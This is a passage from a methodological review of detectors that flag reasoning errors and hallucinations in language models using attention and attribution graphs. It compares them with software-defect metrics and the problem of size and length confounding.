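Noël tested seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The models read finished proofs of problems from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. CRV's graphs, by contrast, come from a model's own solutions.

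On the best measure for each model, valid and invalid proofs differed by a Cohen's *d* of 2.09 to 3.30. The largest *d* that Zhao and colleagues report for a CRV statistic on GSM8K is 0.855. A single threshold classified 85.9% to 95.6% of the proofs correctly, but Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold using those same proofs. A model with 32 layers has 160 possible combinations of measure and layer.

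Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by choosing the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and testing them on another. It gave accuracies of 82.8% to 85.9%, compared with about 57% for calling every proof invalid. Noël attributes the difference from the higher figures to calibration and rules out overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter, the threshold. But the measure and layer were also chosen using the data, so the nested figures are a better guide to performance on new proofs.

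### Validity or authorship

Differences in writing style could also explain these results. Noël began with 154 valid proofs, all written by humans, and 300 invalid ones, all written by models. Any difference in style between human and model proofs would therefore also separate valid from invalid ones.

The spectral score had classified many proofs as valid that Lean had rejected, and on inspection many of these were sound. Lean had rejected one proof, that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, only because the check ran out of time. Noël then relabeled 33 to 51 rejected proofs as valid, depending on the model, and reports the main results with these corrected labels. Noël concludes that the score tracks "Platonic validity", the logical coherence of a proof whether or not Lean accepts it.

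Some of Lean's verdicts needed correction. Two raters audited 51 of the relabeled proofs and judged that 64.8% were logically sound but had failed for technical reasons. However, 13.7% were incomplete proofs in which the model admitted failure.

The spectral score also determined which proofs were reconsidered, so the relabeling was not independent of it. As a result, the corrected data contain 205 valid proofs for Llama-3.2-1B and 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, although a proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it. Noël describes no similar review of rejected proofs that the score also classified as invalid. Each relabeling changes a classifier error into a correct prediction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 39 relabeled proofs raise accuracy at a fixed threshold by 8.6 percentage points. A fair correction would have raters judge all 300 model-written proofs without seeing the scores.

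Even after relabeling, authorship remains a very good predictor of validity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the valid class contains 154 human proofs and 39 model proofs, and the invalid class contains 261 model proofs. A classifier that perfectly separated human proofs from model proofs, without assessing their logic, would classify 415 of the 454 proofs correctly (91.4%), which is higher than every nested cross-validation result.

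One of Noël's two controls for authorship compared 16 model-written proofs that were sound but rejected by Lean with 16 that contained real errors. Only the Fiedler value in the last layer separated the groups (*d* = 1.30, *p* = 0.002), a result Noël calls suggestive. The 16 sound proofs appear to come from the relabeled set, which would weaken the result further, because those proofs had already been selected by spectral score for their resemblance to valid ones.

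The other control used only human proofs, 40 of which Noël corrupted by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average HFER in the last layer rose from 0.331 for valid proofs to 0.378 for corrupted ones (*d* = 1.10), and the other measures also changed significantly, so authorship can't explain the whole signal.

The invalid proofs in the main dataset had an average HFER of 0.450, so corrupting proofs reproduced only about two-fifths of the original gap. The rest could come from authorship or from more serious errors in the model-written proofs. The control also doesn't isolate logic, since deleting a step shortens a proof and a wrong lemma introduces an unexpected name. Harmless edits, such as replacing a lemma with an equivalent one, would show how much of the change comes from editing alone.

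Proof search provides better evidence that HFER is linked to validity. Noël took 16 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each theorem and used HFER to choose one. The chosen attempt was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% when choosing at random and 29.8% when choosing by log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence in the text. Authorship can't explain this gain because the same model wrote every attempt. However, log-probability had a slightly higher AUROC, at 97.9% against 96.2% for HFER. Combining the two raised the success rate to 37.1%, so HFER seems to add information that log-probability lacks.

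Two other results are easier to explain by surface features than by coherent reasoning:

- **The signal is already strong in the first layer.** In Llama-3.2-1B, the Fiedler value of the first layer separates valid from invalid proofs with a *d* of 3.02. Attention in this layer depends only on the tokens and their positions, before the model has combined information from different tokens.
- **The signal is strongest where there is least reasoning.** In Llama-3.1-8B, *d* is 6.69 for proofs that consist of a single Lean command and 1.31 for those with seven or more.

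The effect is also much smaller for reasoning in ordinary language. On 227 chains of thought for MATH, a set of competition problems, *d* was 0.78 for Llama-3.2-1B. The spectral threshold was right 77.1% of the time, barely more than the 76.6% for always predicting the more common label. On a balanced subset of 106, its accuracy was 68.4%. Ordinary-language reasoning is the setting closest to CRV's word problems, and Noël limits the paper's claims to formal proofs.

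### What symmetric measures cannot see

Averaging every attention weight with its reverse discards the direction in which information flows. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, worked out what this costs. They split a normalized attention matrix *M* into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\top})$$

Transposing *M* reverses every edge. This leaves the symmetric part unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part. Their theorem states that if a measure *F* depends only on the singular values of *M*, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, then

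$$F(M) = F(M^{\top})$$

The smallest example has two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In *M* the second token attends to the first, and in the transpose the first attends to the second. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0, so any measure based only on those values is the same for both. The theorem applies to several published hallucination detectors. Noël's measures have the same limitation, because *W* is identical for *A* and its transpose.

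The eigenvalues of a symmetrized attention graph do not show which token attends to which. Most language models let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the order of the tokens determines the direction of every edge, but the eigenvalues do not record that order. Suppose that in one text, the second, third and fourth tokens each place 0.3 of their attention on the first, and in another, the fourth token places 0.3 on each of the first three. After symmetrization, both graphs have one central token joined to three others by edges of weight 0.15, and both have eigenvalues 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6.

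In a chain of reasoning, the first pattern could be one premise that supports three conclusions, and the second could be one conclusion that draws on three premises. Models may fail more often when they combine many earlier results, but a Fiedler value can't distinguish those steps from a premise that supports many conclusions.

CRV has a similar weakness, although its graphs are directed. Reversing every edge of an attribution graph would leave all of CRV's twelve topological statistics unchanged, including density, degree centrality and betweenness centrality, except the shortest path from input to output.

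The theorem does not show that direction helps to predict errors. Dahlem and colleagues tested a measure of how asymmetric the attention is, and its AUROC on hallucination benchmarks was mostly between 53% and 63%. But this measure also has the same value for *M* and its transpose, so it can't show whether direction helps. An exploratory score that kept the direction added information in some cases but was not a reliable detector across models. None of these tests used reasoning errors.

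### Detectors of hallucinated answers

Most detectors based on attention graphs look for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, usually in short factual answers. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model loses context when too much information has to pass through one token. It measures such bottlenecks with Forman–Ricci curvature, which compares an edge with the alternative routes around it. Curvature is slow to compute on large graphs, so the detector uses faster substitutes for each attention head: how widely tokens share attention, the entropy of the attention weights and how strongly tokens attend to themselves. A linear classifier combines these numbers.

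Jalilifard and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B on two sets of factual questions. Their detector generally had a higher AUROC than one based on Laplacian eigenvalues, but the pattern it detected varied by model. Hallucinated answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B had more self-attention in most heads, while those from Llama and Mistral mostly had less. The detector was weakest on Qwen3-32B, the only one of the four models that writes out extended reasoning, and they suggest this reasoning may be why.

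Dahlem and colleagues measured conductance, which is low when a graph has a tight bottleneck, and found that its relationship to hallucination reversed between datasets. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval, a general benchmark, but high conductance on MedHallu, a medical one. Their best measures had AUROCs of 62% to 84% after they controlled for answer length, but they used the labels to decide whether high or low values counted as a warning. A user would need labeled examples from a new task to do the same.

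Training another classifier on the text alone is a simple way to check whether an internal graph adds anything. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It used a different kind of graph, whose nodes are neurons and whose edges record how closely two neurons' activations correlate across tokens. The answers came from a benchmark, and half were hallucinated.

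| Classifier's input | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 50.0% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Average word embedding | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Neuron-correlation graph | 78.9% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

These accuracies rule out text length and a crude summary of vocabulary as full explanations. Stronger textual explanations remain possible, because averaging word embeddings discards word order and both text classifiers were linear, whereas the graph classifier was a neural network. The graph's advantage may also be somewhat overstated, since the figures are the best test results from any point in training. A text-only control of this kind would still be valuable for Noël's proofs. If a classifier could separate the 154 human proofs from the 300 model proofs by their vocabulary, the large spectral effects would be much less surprising.

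### Graphs of the written steps

A graph of the written reasoning describes how the written steps fit together, regardless of what the model computed internally. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT2Graph, which builds such graphs automatically. A program splits the text at words such as "Therefore" and "Wait". For each pair of steps, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then classifies whether the later one depends on the earlier one. It rates the strength of each dependency from 0 to 10 and labels its type, such as inference, background information or repetition. The program merges repeated steps into one node.

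A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbors, then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives each edge's type and strength and each step's position and number of connections, but none of the text. Banfi and colleagues tested it on solutions to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the results for 545 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

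| Classifier's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graph statistics (size, density and degrees) | 60.5% |
| Length of the solution | 65.9% |
| Steps in order, without edges | 66.1% |
| Graph without edge types | 66.1% |
| Averaged step and edge features, without connections | 68.4% |
| Full graph | 70.5% |

The graph statistics, which are the closest equivalent to CRV's approach, did worse than length alone. The graph without edge types did only 0.2 points better than length. Differences of a few points are uncertain, because each test set had 100 solutions and accuracies varied by 2 to 5 points between splits. But the results give little reason to think that the graph's shape alone predicts much.

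Most of the full graph's advantage over length depends on the edge types, which are not purely structural. The instructions to Llama define an inference as a step that is the direct logical consequence of an earlier one. Assigning that label requires judging the content of the reasoning, so the labels may carry some information about validity to the classifier even though it does not receive the text.

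Banfi and colleagues also looked for the steps that mattered most to the classifier. They used GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of nodes sufficient to preserve a prediction, and then fitted a regression to find which properties made a step important. Normalized position (how far through the solution a step comes) accounted for 54.9% of the importance in correct solutions and 22.8% in incorrect ones. The important steps in correct solutions were mostly in the first quarter, where the model plans its approach. In incorrect solutions, they were more often later steps that combined many earlier ones.

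The 54.9% describes the explanations of the classifier's predictions and is not a share of its accuracy. When Banfi and colleagues removed both measures of position and retrained, accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, to 68.3%. Removing the information about connections lowered it by 4.1 points. The connections may partly stand in for position, because the graphs built with Llama include only dependencies of later steps on earlier ones. The first step of a solution therefore starts with no incoming edges, while the last can have many. An apparent effect of "synthesis" steps could partly be an effect of their late position, or vice versa.

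The classifier's success with whole solutions did not extend to individual errors. Banfi and colleagues trained a similar network to classify each step, using labels from GPT-5 Mini as the reference. It recognized 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of those labeled as hallucinated, a category that includes wrong calculations. They conclude that such errors lie within a step and leave little trace in its relations to other steps. For example, the premature multiplication 7 * 14 = 98 depends on the earlier result 5 + 9 = 14, and so would the correct next step, 14 + 7 = 21, so the two could have exactly the same place in the graph.

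## Software metrics and the problem of size

Banfi and colleagues found that the length of written reasoning predicted wrong answers better than the statistics of its graph did. Software engineers have compared graph measures with simpler ones for much longer. *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2008), the closest precedent for CRV, predicted which Windows Server 2003 binaries would have bugs.

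For each binary in the dependency graph, they computed about 60 measures from social network analysis, a set of methods for studying ties between people. Some, such as betweenness centrality, describe a binary's position in the whole graph. Others describe its ego network, which contains the binary and its direct neighbors.

In CRV, each reasoning step has its own graph, whereas a program has a single graph in which each binary is one node. Ego networks are therefore more like attribution graphs, because each node has its own ego network with its own size and density. A file with four neighbors has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of neighbors, so if three dependencies run between those neighbors, the density of the ego network is 3/12, or 0.25. A file with eight neighbors has 56 pairs and would need 14 dependencies for the same density. Longer files tend to refer to more files, so a file's length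 can affect both its number of neighbors and the density.

Zimmermann and Nagappan trained their models on a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 300 times. Models built on network measures did about 10% better than models built on code metrics. They had data from only one release of Windows, so they couldn't test whether the models would work on the next one.

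### Replications on other software

*Validation of network measures as indicators of defective modules in software systems* (Tosun, Turhan and Bener, 2009) repeated the comparison on three small embedded programs and two versions of Eclipse, a large programming tool. Network measures were important indicators of defects in Eclipse but were not significant indicators in the small programs.

Premraj and Herzig (2011), in *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects*, found no such weakness in small projects. They studied Eclipse and two smaller Java projects, JRuby and ArgoUML, using about 58 network measures and 8 code metrics. On random splits of a single release, the network measures raised accuracy by 20–25%, twice the improvement on Windows, with especially good results on the smaller projects.

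This advantage disappeared when Premraj and Herzig trained on one release and tested on the next, or trained on one project and tested on another. These are the tests that matter in practice, because nobody needs predictions for a release whose bugs are already known. Premraj and Herzig concluded that code metrics may be preferable, since they are fewer and easier to collect.

The contrast between the tests is smaller than the significance levels suggest. The 300 random splits reused the same files, so they contain much less independent evidence than 300 separate results would. The tests on new releases had only one result from each of six learning algorithms for each set of metrics, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Random splits may also overstate the value of network measures in particular, because they put many of a file's neighbors in the training set, and a single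 bug fix often touches several connected files.

In *Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction*, Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2022) used a larger sample, 30 versions of nine open-source Java projects. They also made the comparison fairer to code metrics by testing 54 of them against 64 network measures. They trained their models on data from the same version of a project, its earlier versions or a different project.

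One of their scores, effort reduction, accounts for how much code a reviewer has to read. Suppose a model flags files that contain 20% of the lines and 50% of the defects. A reviewer who picked lines at random would have to read half the code to find half the defects, so the model reduces the effort by 60%.

The table shows how often a model clearly outperformed one trained on code metrics alone. "Clearly" means that the difference was statistically significant and that a random run of the model beat a random run of the code-metrics model about two-thirds of the time or more.

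| Training data | Network measures, AUROC | Both, AUROC | Network measures, effort reduction | Both, effort reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same version | 4 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Earlier versions | 2 of 21 | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Another project | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Gong and colleagues found that network measures alone rarely beat code metrics by AUROC, but often helped when added to code metrics from the same version. They helped less often on later versions and never on other projects. The counts measure how consistent each advantage was across repeated runs, not its size, and Gong and colleagues note that some improvements were marginal.

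Network measures did better on effort reduction, possibly because many of the code metrics count things that long files have more of, such as lines, statements and methods. A model that relies on these metrics will tend to rank the longest files first for review, and those files often have defects but take the most time to read.

Gong and colleagues recommend treating ego-network and whole-graph measures as separate groups. Ego-network measures reduced effort most often on later versions, and whole-graph measures most often on other projects. This advice needs confirmation on new data. They compared six sets of metrics on eleven scores in three settings, so some set was likely to come out ahead in each setting by chance.

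In 15 of the 21 versions, at least half the modules had the same status, defective or not, as in the previous version. The code metrics of these modules also hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.97 between versions, compared with 0.86 for network measures. This may explain why code metrics predicted the number of defects so well on later versions, since a model based on them could do well by flagging the same modules again.

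Among the modules whose status had changed, network measures did better on three of four scores. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that network measures are useful, but the comparison favors any measure that fluctuates, because a model that repeats its earlier correct prediction will be wrong about a module whose status has changed.

Size could still explain part of what network measures contribute. Gong and colleagues correlated each module's lines of code with its number of defects. The median correlation was only 0.3, and they conclude that their models do not rely solely on size. However, size could fully explain a network measure's modest association with defects, even if size is itself only a modest predictor. The gains from combining the two kinds of metrics are better evidence, because the 54 code metrics already include lines of code, so an improvement from adding network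 measures reflects information that the line count didn't provide.

### Object-oriented metrics before and after adjusting for size

In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) tested whether size explained why popular code metrics were associated with faults. One of these metrics is coupling, the number of other classes that a class uses or is used by. The theory was that a programmer working on a highly coupled class has to keep many other classes in mind, and so makes more mistakes. Researchers had mostly tested such metrics one at a time, and had declared a metric valid if it was associated with faults.

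El Emam and colleagues illustrated the flaw in this procedure with invented figures for 220 classes:

| Classes | Coupling | Faulty | Not faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | High | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| All | Low | 19 | 91 | 17% |
| Large | High | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Large | Low | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Small | High | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Small | Low | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Across all classes, coupling appears to predict faults very well. The odds of a fault are 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, which gives an odds ratio of (91 × 91)/(19 × 19) = 22.9. Among large classes, however, the odds ratio is (90 × 1)/(9 × 10) = 1, and among small classes it is also 1, so coupling adds no information about faults once the size of a class is known. Coupling predicts faults overall only because 99 of the 110 large classes have high coupling, compared with 11 of the 110 small ones.

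El Emam and colleagues then examined a telecommunications framework written in C++. Its developers had traced failures in the field to 192 faults, which lay in 70 of the 174 classes. For each of the seven metrics with enough data, El Emam and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on that metric alone. If the metric seemed to be associated with faults, they fitted a second regression that also included size, measured in lines of code.

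A rise of one standard deviation σ in a metric multiplies the odds of a fault by exp(*w*σ), where *w* is the metric's weight in the regression. A factor of 1 means no association. The table shows this factor with and without size in the regression, for the five metrics taken to the second stage.

| Metric | What it counts | Rank correlation with lines of code | Odds factor without size | Odds factor with size |
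|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | Methods (the functions of a class), weighted by their branches | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | Methods of the class and those they call | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| NMA | Methods that a class adds to those it inherits | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| CBO | Other classes to which the class is coupled | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| LCOM | Pairs of methods that share no data, minus pairs that do | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

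No metric had a statistically significant association with faults once the regression included size, whereas size was significant every time. CBO's association with faults nearly disappeared, even though CBO correlates only moderately with size. Adding the main programmer's identity, for the 159 classes where it was known, did not change the pattern.

Size could account for the metrics' associations with faults, even though it was a weak predictor, because those associations were also weak. The regressions that included size explained only about 6% or 7% of the uncertainty about which classes were faulty.

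### The dispute over the argument

*The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2001) presented the argument in a journal and started a dispute about what it proves. The argument combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

There is good evidence that large classes have more faults, though the strength of the link varies. El Emam and colleagues cite rank correlations between size and fault count of 0.76 in one C++ system and 0.53 in another, while the median in Gong and colleagues' data is 0.3. Many metrics also rise with size. Metrics like WMC do so almost by definition, because a class with more methods nearly always has more lines.

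Metrics lose their association with faults among classes of equal size in some systems but not in others. A second report by El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999), tested 24 metrics on another C++ telecommunications system, which had 85 classes. Four metrics were still related to faults after controlling for size, and two of these, both measures of coupling, were useful for prediction. One of the two was CBO, which had failed the same test in the first system. El Emam and colleagues also reanalyzed Cartwright and Shepperd's data on 32 C++ classes. Six design metrics, including the number of attributes in a class, remained associated with the number of defects.

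Even in the 174-class system, the loss of significance does not prove that the metrics contribute nothing. El Emam and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, concluding that size can't be a confounder because faulty and sound classes don't differ significantly in size. The same caution applies to their own estimates for RFC and WMC, which are imprecise because both metrics correlate so closely with size that few classes combine a high metric value with small size, or the reverse. Standard diagnostics showed no severe collinearity, but with only 70 faulty classes, the analysis could still have missed a modest real association.

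The most contested claim is that size is a confounder at all. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size..."*, argued that size can't be one, because a confounder must come causally before the variable whose effect it distorts. Developers can measure many object-oriented metrics at least as early as size. Coupling, for example, may be settled in the design, before anyone writes the code. Evanco also argued that adding size to a regression can produce an internally inconsistent model.

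Causes are not always measured before their effects. The amount of work a class has to do exists before its design and could determine both its coupling and its eventual length. In that case, the amount of work is the true confounder, and lines of code are a proxy for it. Adjusting for lines of code would then remove much of the false association, but not all of it, because the proxy is imperfect.

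Evanco's objection is stronger when coupling itself makes a class longer. A class that uses ten others needs lines of code to create them, call them and handle their errors. Size is then partly a consequence of coupling, so a regression that holds size fixed removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

### Confounders, mediators and moderators

A third variable can be related to a metric and to faults in several ways, and the right treatment depends on which of them applies:

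| Role of size | What happens | Result of adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Size, or something it stands for, raises both the metric and the number of faults | A false signal disappears |
| Mediator | A high value of the metric makes the class larger, and this causes faults | A real signal disappears |
| Moderator | The metric matters more, or less, in large classes than in small ones | An average hides the difference unless the model allows for it |

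In a linear model, confounding and mediation can leave exactly the same traces in the data. Suppose that each extra dependency goes with *a* more lines of code, and that each line goes with *b* more faults among classes with equal numbers of dependencies. Let *c* be the number of extra faults per dependency when the regression ignores size, and *c′* the number when it includes size. Then

$$c = c' + ab$$

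If *a* is 20, *b* is 0.005 and *c′* is 0, then *c* is 0.1, so ten extra dependencies go with one extra fault. If the dependencies made the class longer and the length caused the fault, then removing ten dependencies and the code that uses them would prevent one fault. If the class has many dependencies only because it does a lot, removing them without reducing what it does would prevent none. The regression coefficients are the same in both cases. The invented table of 220 classes is just as ambiguous, because high coupling might be why 99 of the classes are large.

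Both processes can also operate at once. A class may have many dependencies because it does a lot of work, and those dependencies may make it longer still. In that case, the unadjusted figure will overstate the effect of coupling, and the adjusted figure may understate it.

Size can also moderate the association between a metric and faults, so that its strength depends on class size. Suppose high coupling raises the share of faulty classes from 5% to 6% among small classes and from 30% to 60% among large ones. An average effect would overstate the association for small classes and understate it for large ones. Researchers can test for moderation by adding the product of the metric and size to the regression, which lets the metric's coefficient vary with size. El Emam and colleagues did this for each metric and found no significant interaction, but interactions are hard to detect with 174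 classes.

### Later tests of the size effect

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues studied six open-source systems and found that size generally distorts the associations between object-oriented metrics and faults. They proposed removing its influence by predicting each metric from size with a linear regression and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the regression predicts 9 dependencies for a 300-line class, a class of that size with 12 dependencies gets a value of 3. They report that fault-prediction models generally ranked and classified classes significantly better after this correction, and they recommend making it routine.

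Adjusting a metric for size removes information that helps predict faults. But if a linear or logistic model also includes size, replacing the metric with its size-adjusted version can't change the predictions, because the model can rebuild the original metric from the adjusted one and size. Any improvement must therefore come from something else, such as how a procedure chooses among many correlated metrics. The correction could still make such a model easier to interpret, since each adjusted metric describes how a class differs from others of its size.

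Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, questioned the statistical tests in both lines of work. El Emam and colleagues had compared regressions with and without size. Tahir and colleagues pointed out that this comparison often misses real indirect effects and doesn't measure how large they are. Zhou and colleagues had used the Sobel test, which divides the estimated indirect effect, the product *ab*, by its estimated standard error. The test assumes that estimates of this product follow a bell curve, but they are often skewed.

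Tahir and colleagues used bootstrapping, which avoids that assumption. They repeatedly drew a random sample of classes, with replacement, and calculated the indirect effect each time. If nearly all the results fall on the same side of zero, the effect is probably not due to chance. They did this for seven metrics in 23 systems, and analyzed both the number of defects in a class and whether it had any.

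Size consistently mediated the association with defects for only one metric, CBO. It also appeared to moderate the association between defects and fan-out, a measure of a class's outgoing dependencies. For the other metrics, the effect of size was significant in only some systems. Tahir and colleagues therefore recommend testing for a size effect in each new dataset, instead of always adjusting for size or always ignoring it.

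The results of Tahir and colleagues are good evidence that the size effect varies between systems, but weaker evidence about whether size is a mediator or a confounder. They treat the "confounding effect" of the earlier studies as mediation. Bootstrapping improves the estimate of *ab*, but this product can be far from zero whether size is a mediator or a confounder. The statistical test assumes the direction of the causal arrows, so a researcher has to justify that direction with knowledge of how developers design and write classes, or with an experiment.

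### Prediction and explanation

El Emam and colleagues distinguish two uses for a validated metric. A team can use it to find classes that are likely to have faults, or to set a rule for programmers, such as a maximum amount of coupling. They note that a rule requires a causal relationship, whereas an association is enough to find risky classes.

For prediction, the causal role of size matters little as long as the association persists. A team that wants to know where to look for bugs can keep size in the model and test whether the other metrics improve its predictions. A fair test compares a model that uses size alone with one that uses size and the other metrics, on classes that were not used to fit either model. If the two do equally well, the team doesn't need to collect the other metrics, though this result doesn't show how well a size-only model would work on a new project.

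A detector of reasoning errors needs the same comparison with size, measured in tokens. None of CRV's ten baselines is a token count.

Explaining faults is harder than predicting them. Suppose a manager limits each class to ten dependencies, and programmers comply by merging classes that used to depend on one another. Coupling would fall and the classes would grow. If coupling causes faults by making code hard to follow, the rule could help, but if the cause is the amount of work in a class, the rule could make matters worse. The manager could not foresee this from a model that predicts faults well, because the model was trained on programs written without the rule.

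Zhao and colleagues also intend CRV for explanation, so they need to know why a graph statistic is associated with errors. Adjusting for length would be a sensible start, but the results would need the same careful interpretation as those for class size. If the adjustment removed a statistic's association with errors, length might have created a false signal. But confused reasoning might instead have made the text longer, and then the adjustment would have removed a real symptom of the confusion.

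Experiments can separate these possibilities by changing one property and holding the others as steady as possible. El Emam and colleagues describe several in which programmers modified programs that did the same job but differed in their use of inheritance, which lets one class build on another. In one set of experiments, a C++ program with three levels of inheritance took less time to modify than a version with none. In a later set, with Java programs, the versions with inheritance mostly took longer to modify.

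The researchers who ran the Java experiments found an explanation for the conflict. The time programmers needed was strongly correlated with the number of methods they had to trace to make the change, and this number was much larger in the Java programs than in the C++ ones. The researchers concluded that inheritance depth did not itself cause the difficulty. A metric that counts levels of inheritance could still predict trouble in programs where more levels mean more methods to trace, but a rule against deep inheritance would restrict the wrong property.

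## Sequence length hidden in graph statistics

CRV's classifier never receives a token count, but one of its 55 statistics, the number of active features before pruning, is probably nearly proportional to it. Zhao and colleagues trained transcoders that keep at most 128 active features per token in each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each token can contribute up to 128 × 32 = 4,096 active features. Each layer has far more than 128 features available, so it probably reaches the limit for nearly every token. The number of active features before pruning is then close to 4,096 times the number of tokens in the text so far.

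The published values fit this. On GSM8K, the count runs from about 0.5 to 2 million, which corresponds to between 122 and 488 tokens, a reasonable length for some instructions, a word problem and part of its solution. The count must also come before CRV caps each graph at 4,096 features, since a capped count could not reach half a million.

The text so far includes the instructions, the problem and every earlier step, so the count depends mainly on the length of the problem and how far the model has got with it.

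On GSM8K, this count alone appears to predict errors about as well as the full CRV classifier. Counting tokens, without examining the model's internals, might therefore work just as well.

Zhao and colleagues also drew each GSM8K graph one step early, at the last token of the previous step, and the AUROC hardly changed (70.32, against 70.17 at the usual position). This is consistent with the graph statistics reflecting sequence length, because a graph drawn at that point can't contain the faulty calculation but does depend on the length of the problem and the earlier steps. The model could also have been heading for the error already, so length isn't the only possible explanation. On arithmetic, drawing the graph after the step raised the AUROC from 85.95 to 92.47, so the finished step clearly adds predictive information there.

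### Length in the other statistics

Length can also affect statistics that look unrelated to it. Every token has one error node per layer, or 32 per token in Llama 3.1 8B. Before pruning, a 122-token text has about 3,900 error nodes and a 488-token text has about 15,600. CRV's classifier receives the number of error nodes that survive pruning and their total influence, and both could rise with length even if the transcoders were equally accurate on every token.

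The cap on features can also make their average activation depend on text length. It keeps about one in 122 active features from the shorter text and one in 488 from the longer one. Because the cap selects more strictly in the longer text, the average activation of the remaining features could change with length even if the model treated each token in the same way.

Density depends on size because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. If each of *N* nodes has *k* outgoing edges on average, then

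$$\rho = \frac{kN}{N(N-1)} = \frac{k}{N-1}$$

At five edges per node, a graph's density is about 0.05 with 100 nodes and 0.005 with 1,000. In this case, dividing by the number of possible edges makes the statistic fall as the graph grows, even though it looks like a correction for size.

Attribution graphs are much denser than this, and larger ones may also have more edges per node. The pruned graphs for GSM8K have roughly 1,750 to 2,750 features. If the number of nodes varied in the same proportion and the number of edges per node stayed constant, density would fall by about a third between the smallest and largest graphs, for example from 0.32 to 0.20. That drop covers nearly the whole range that Zhao and colleagues plot. The match could be a coincidence, because separate plots of the two statistics don't show whether the larger graphs are sparser.

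Mean degree centrality is always twice the density, so any effect of size on density carries over to it. The number of edges and the sum of their weights also tend to grow with the graph.

All three of CRV's feature families include statistics that vary with sequence length, so removing one family at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did, can't show how much the classifier relies on length. CRV's baselines can't show this either, because none of them counts tokens and the two probes use average hidden states, which removes most of the information about the number of tokens.

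### CodeCircuit

CodeCircuit (He et al., February 2026) is a clearer case, because its labels may also depend on position. The researchers asked Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, to solve the short programming tasks in MBPP, a standard Python benchmark. They also translated the tasks to get solutions in Java and C++. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each line of code as correct or incorrect.

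He and colleagues drew one attribution graph per line, using public transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project. They capped each graph at 8,192 features, twice CRV's limit, and otherwise followed CRV's design closely. The table shows its results on the language it was trained on.

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,447 | 3,126 | 3,423 |
| Incorrect lines | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
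| CodeCircuit's AUROC | 79.89 | 68.06 | 72.21 |
| Best baseline's AUROC | 51.42 | 57.52 | 59.07 |
| CodeCircuit's FPR@95 | 77.84 | 79.66 | 80.51 |

CodeCircuit beats all eight baselines in every language, by 28 points in Python, 11 in Java and 13 in C++. When set to catch 95% of the incorrect lines, it also flags about four-fifths of the correct ones. The baselines are CRV's without the two probes, and none uses the line number or program length.

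The total number of active features again differs between correct and incorrect lines, with a *d* of 0.498. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that count alone would give an AUROC of about 64%. The count depends less closely on length here than in CRV, because the Gemma Scope transcoders don't activate a fixed number of features per token.

### Line number as a predictor

He and colleagues print their instructions to GPT-4o, which assign a 0 to any line with a syntax error. A line that violates the task's requirements also gets a 0, as does every line after it, regardless of content. If the first error in a ten-line program is such a violation at line 6, lines 6 to 10 all count as incorrect, so the line number perfectly separates that program's correct lines from its incorrect ones.

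The separation is weaker when lines from many programs are pooled, because programs go wrong in different places and some never do. Suppose that each line has a 5% chance of containing the first error, provided that all earlier lines were correct. The chance that line *i* is marked wrong is then

$$P(\text{line } i \text{ marked wrong}) = 1 - 0.95^{\,i}$$

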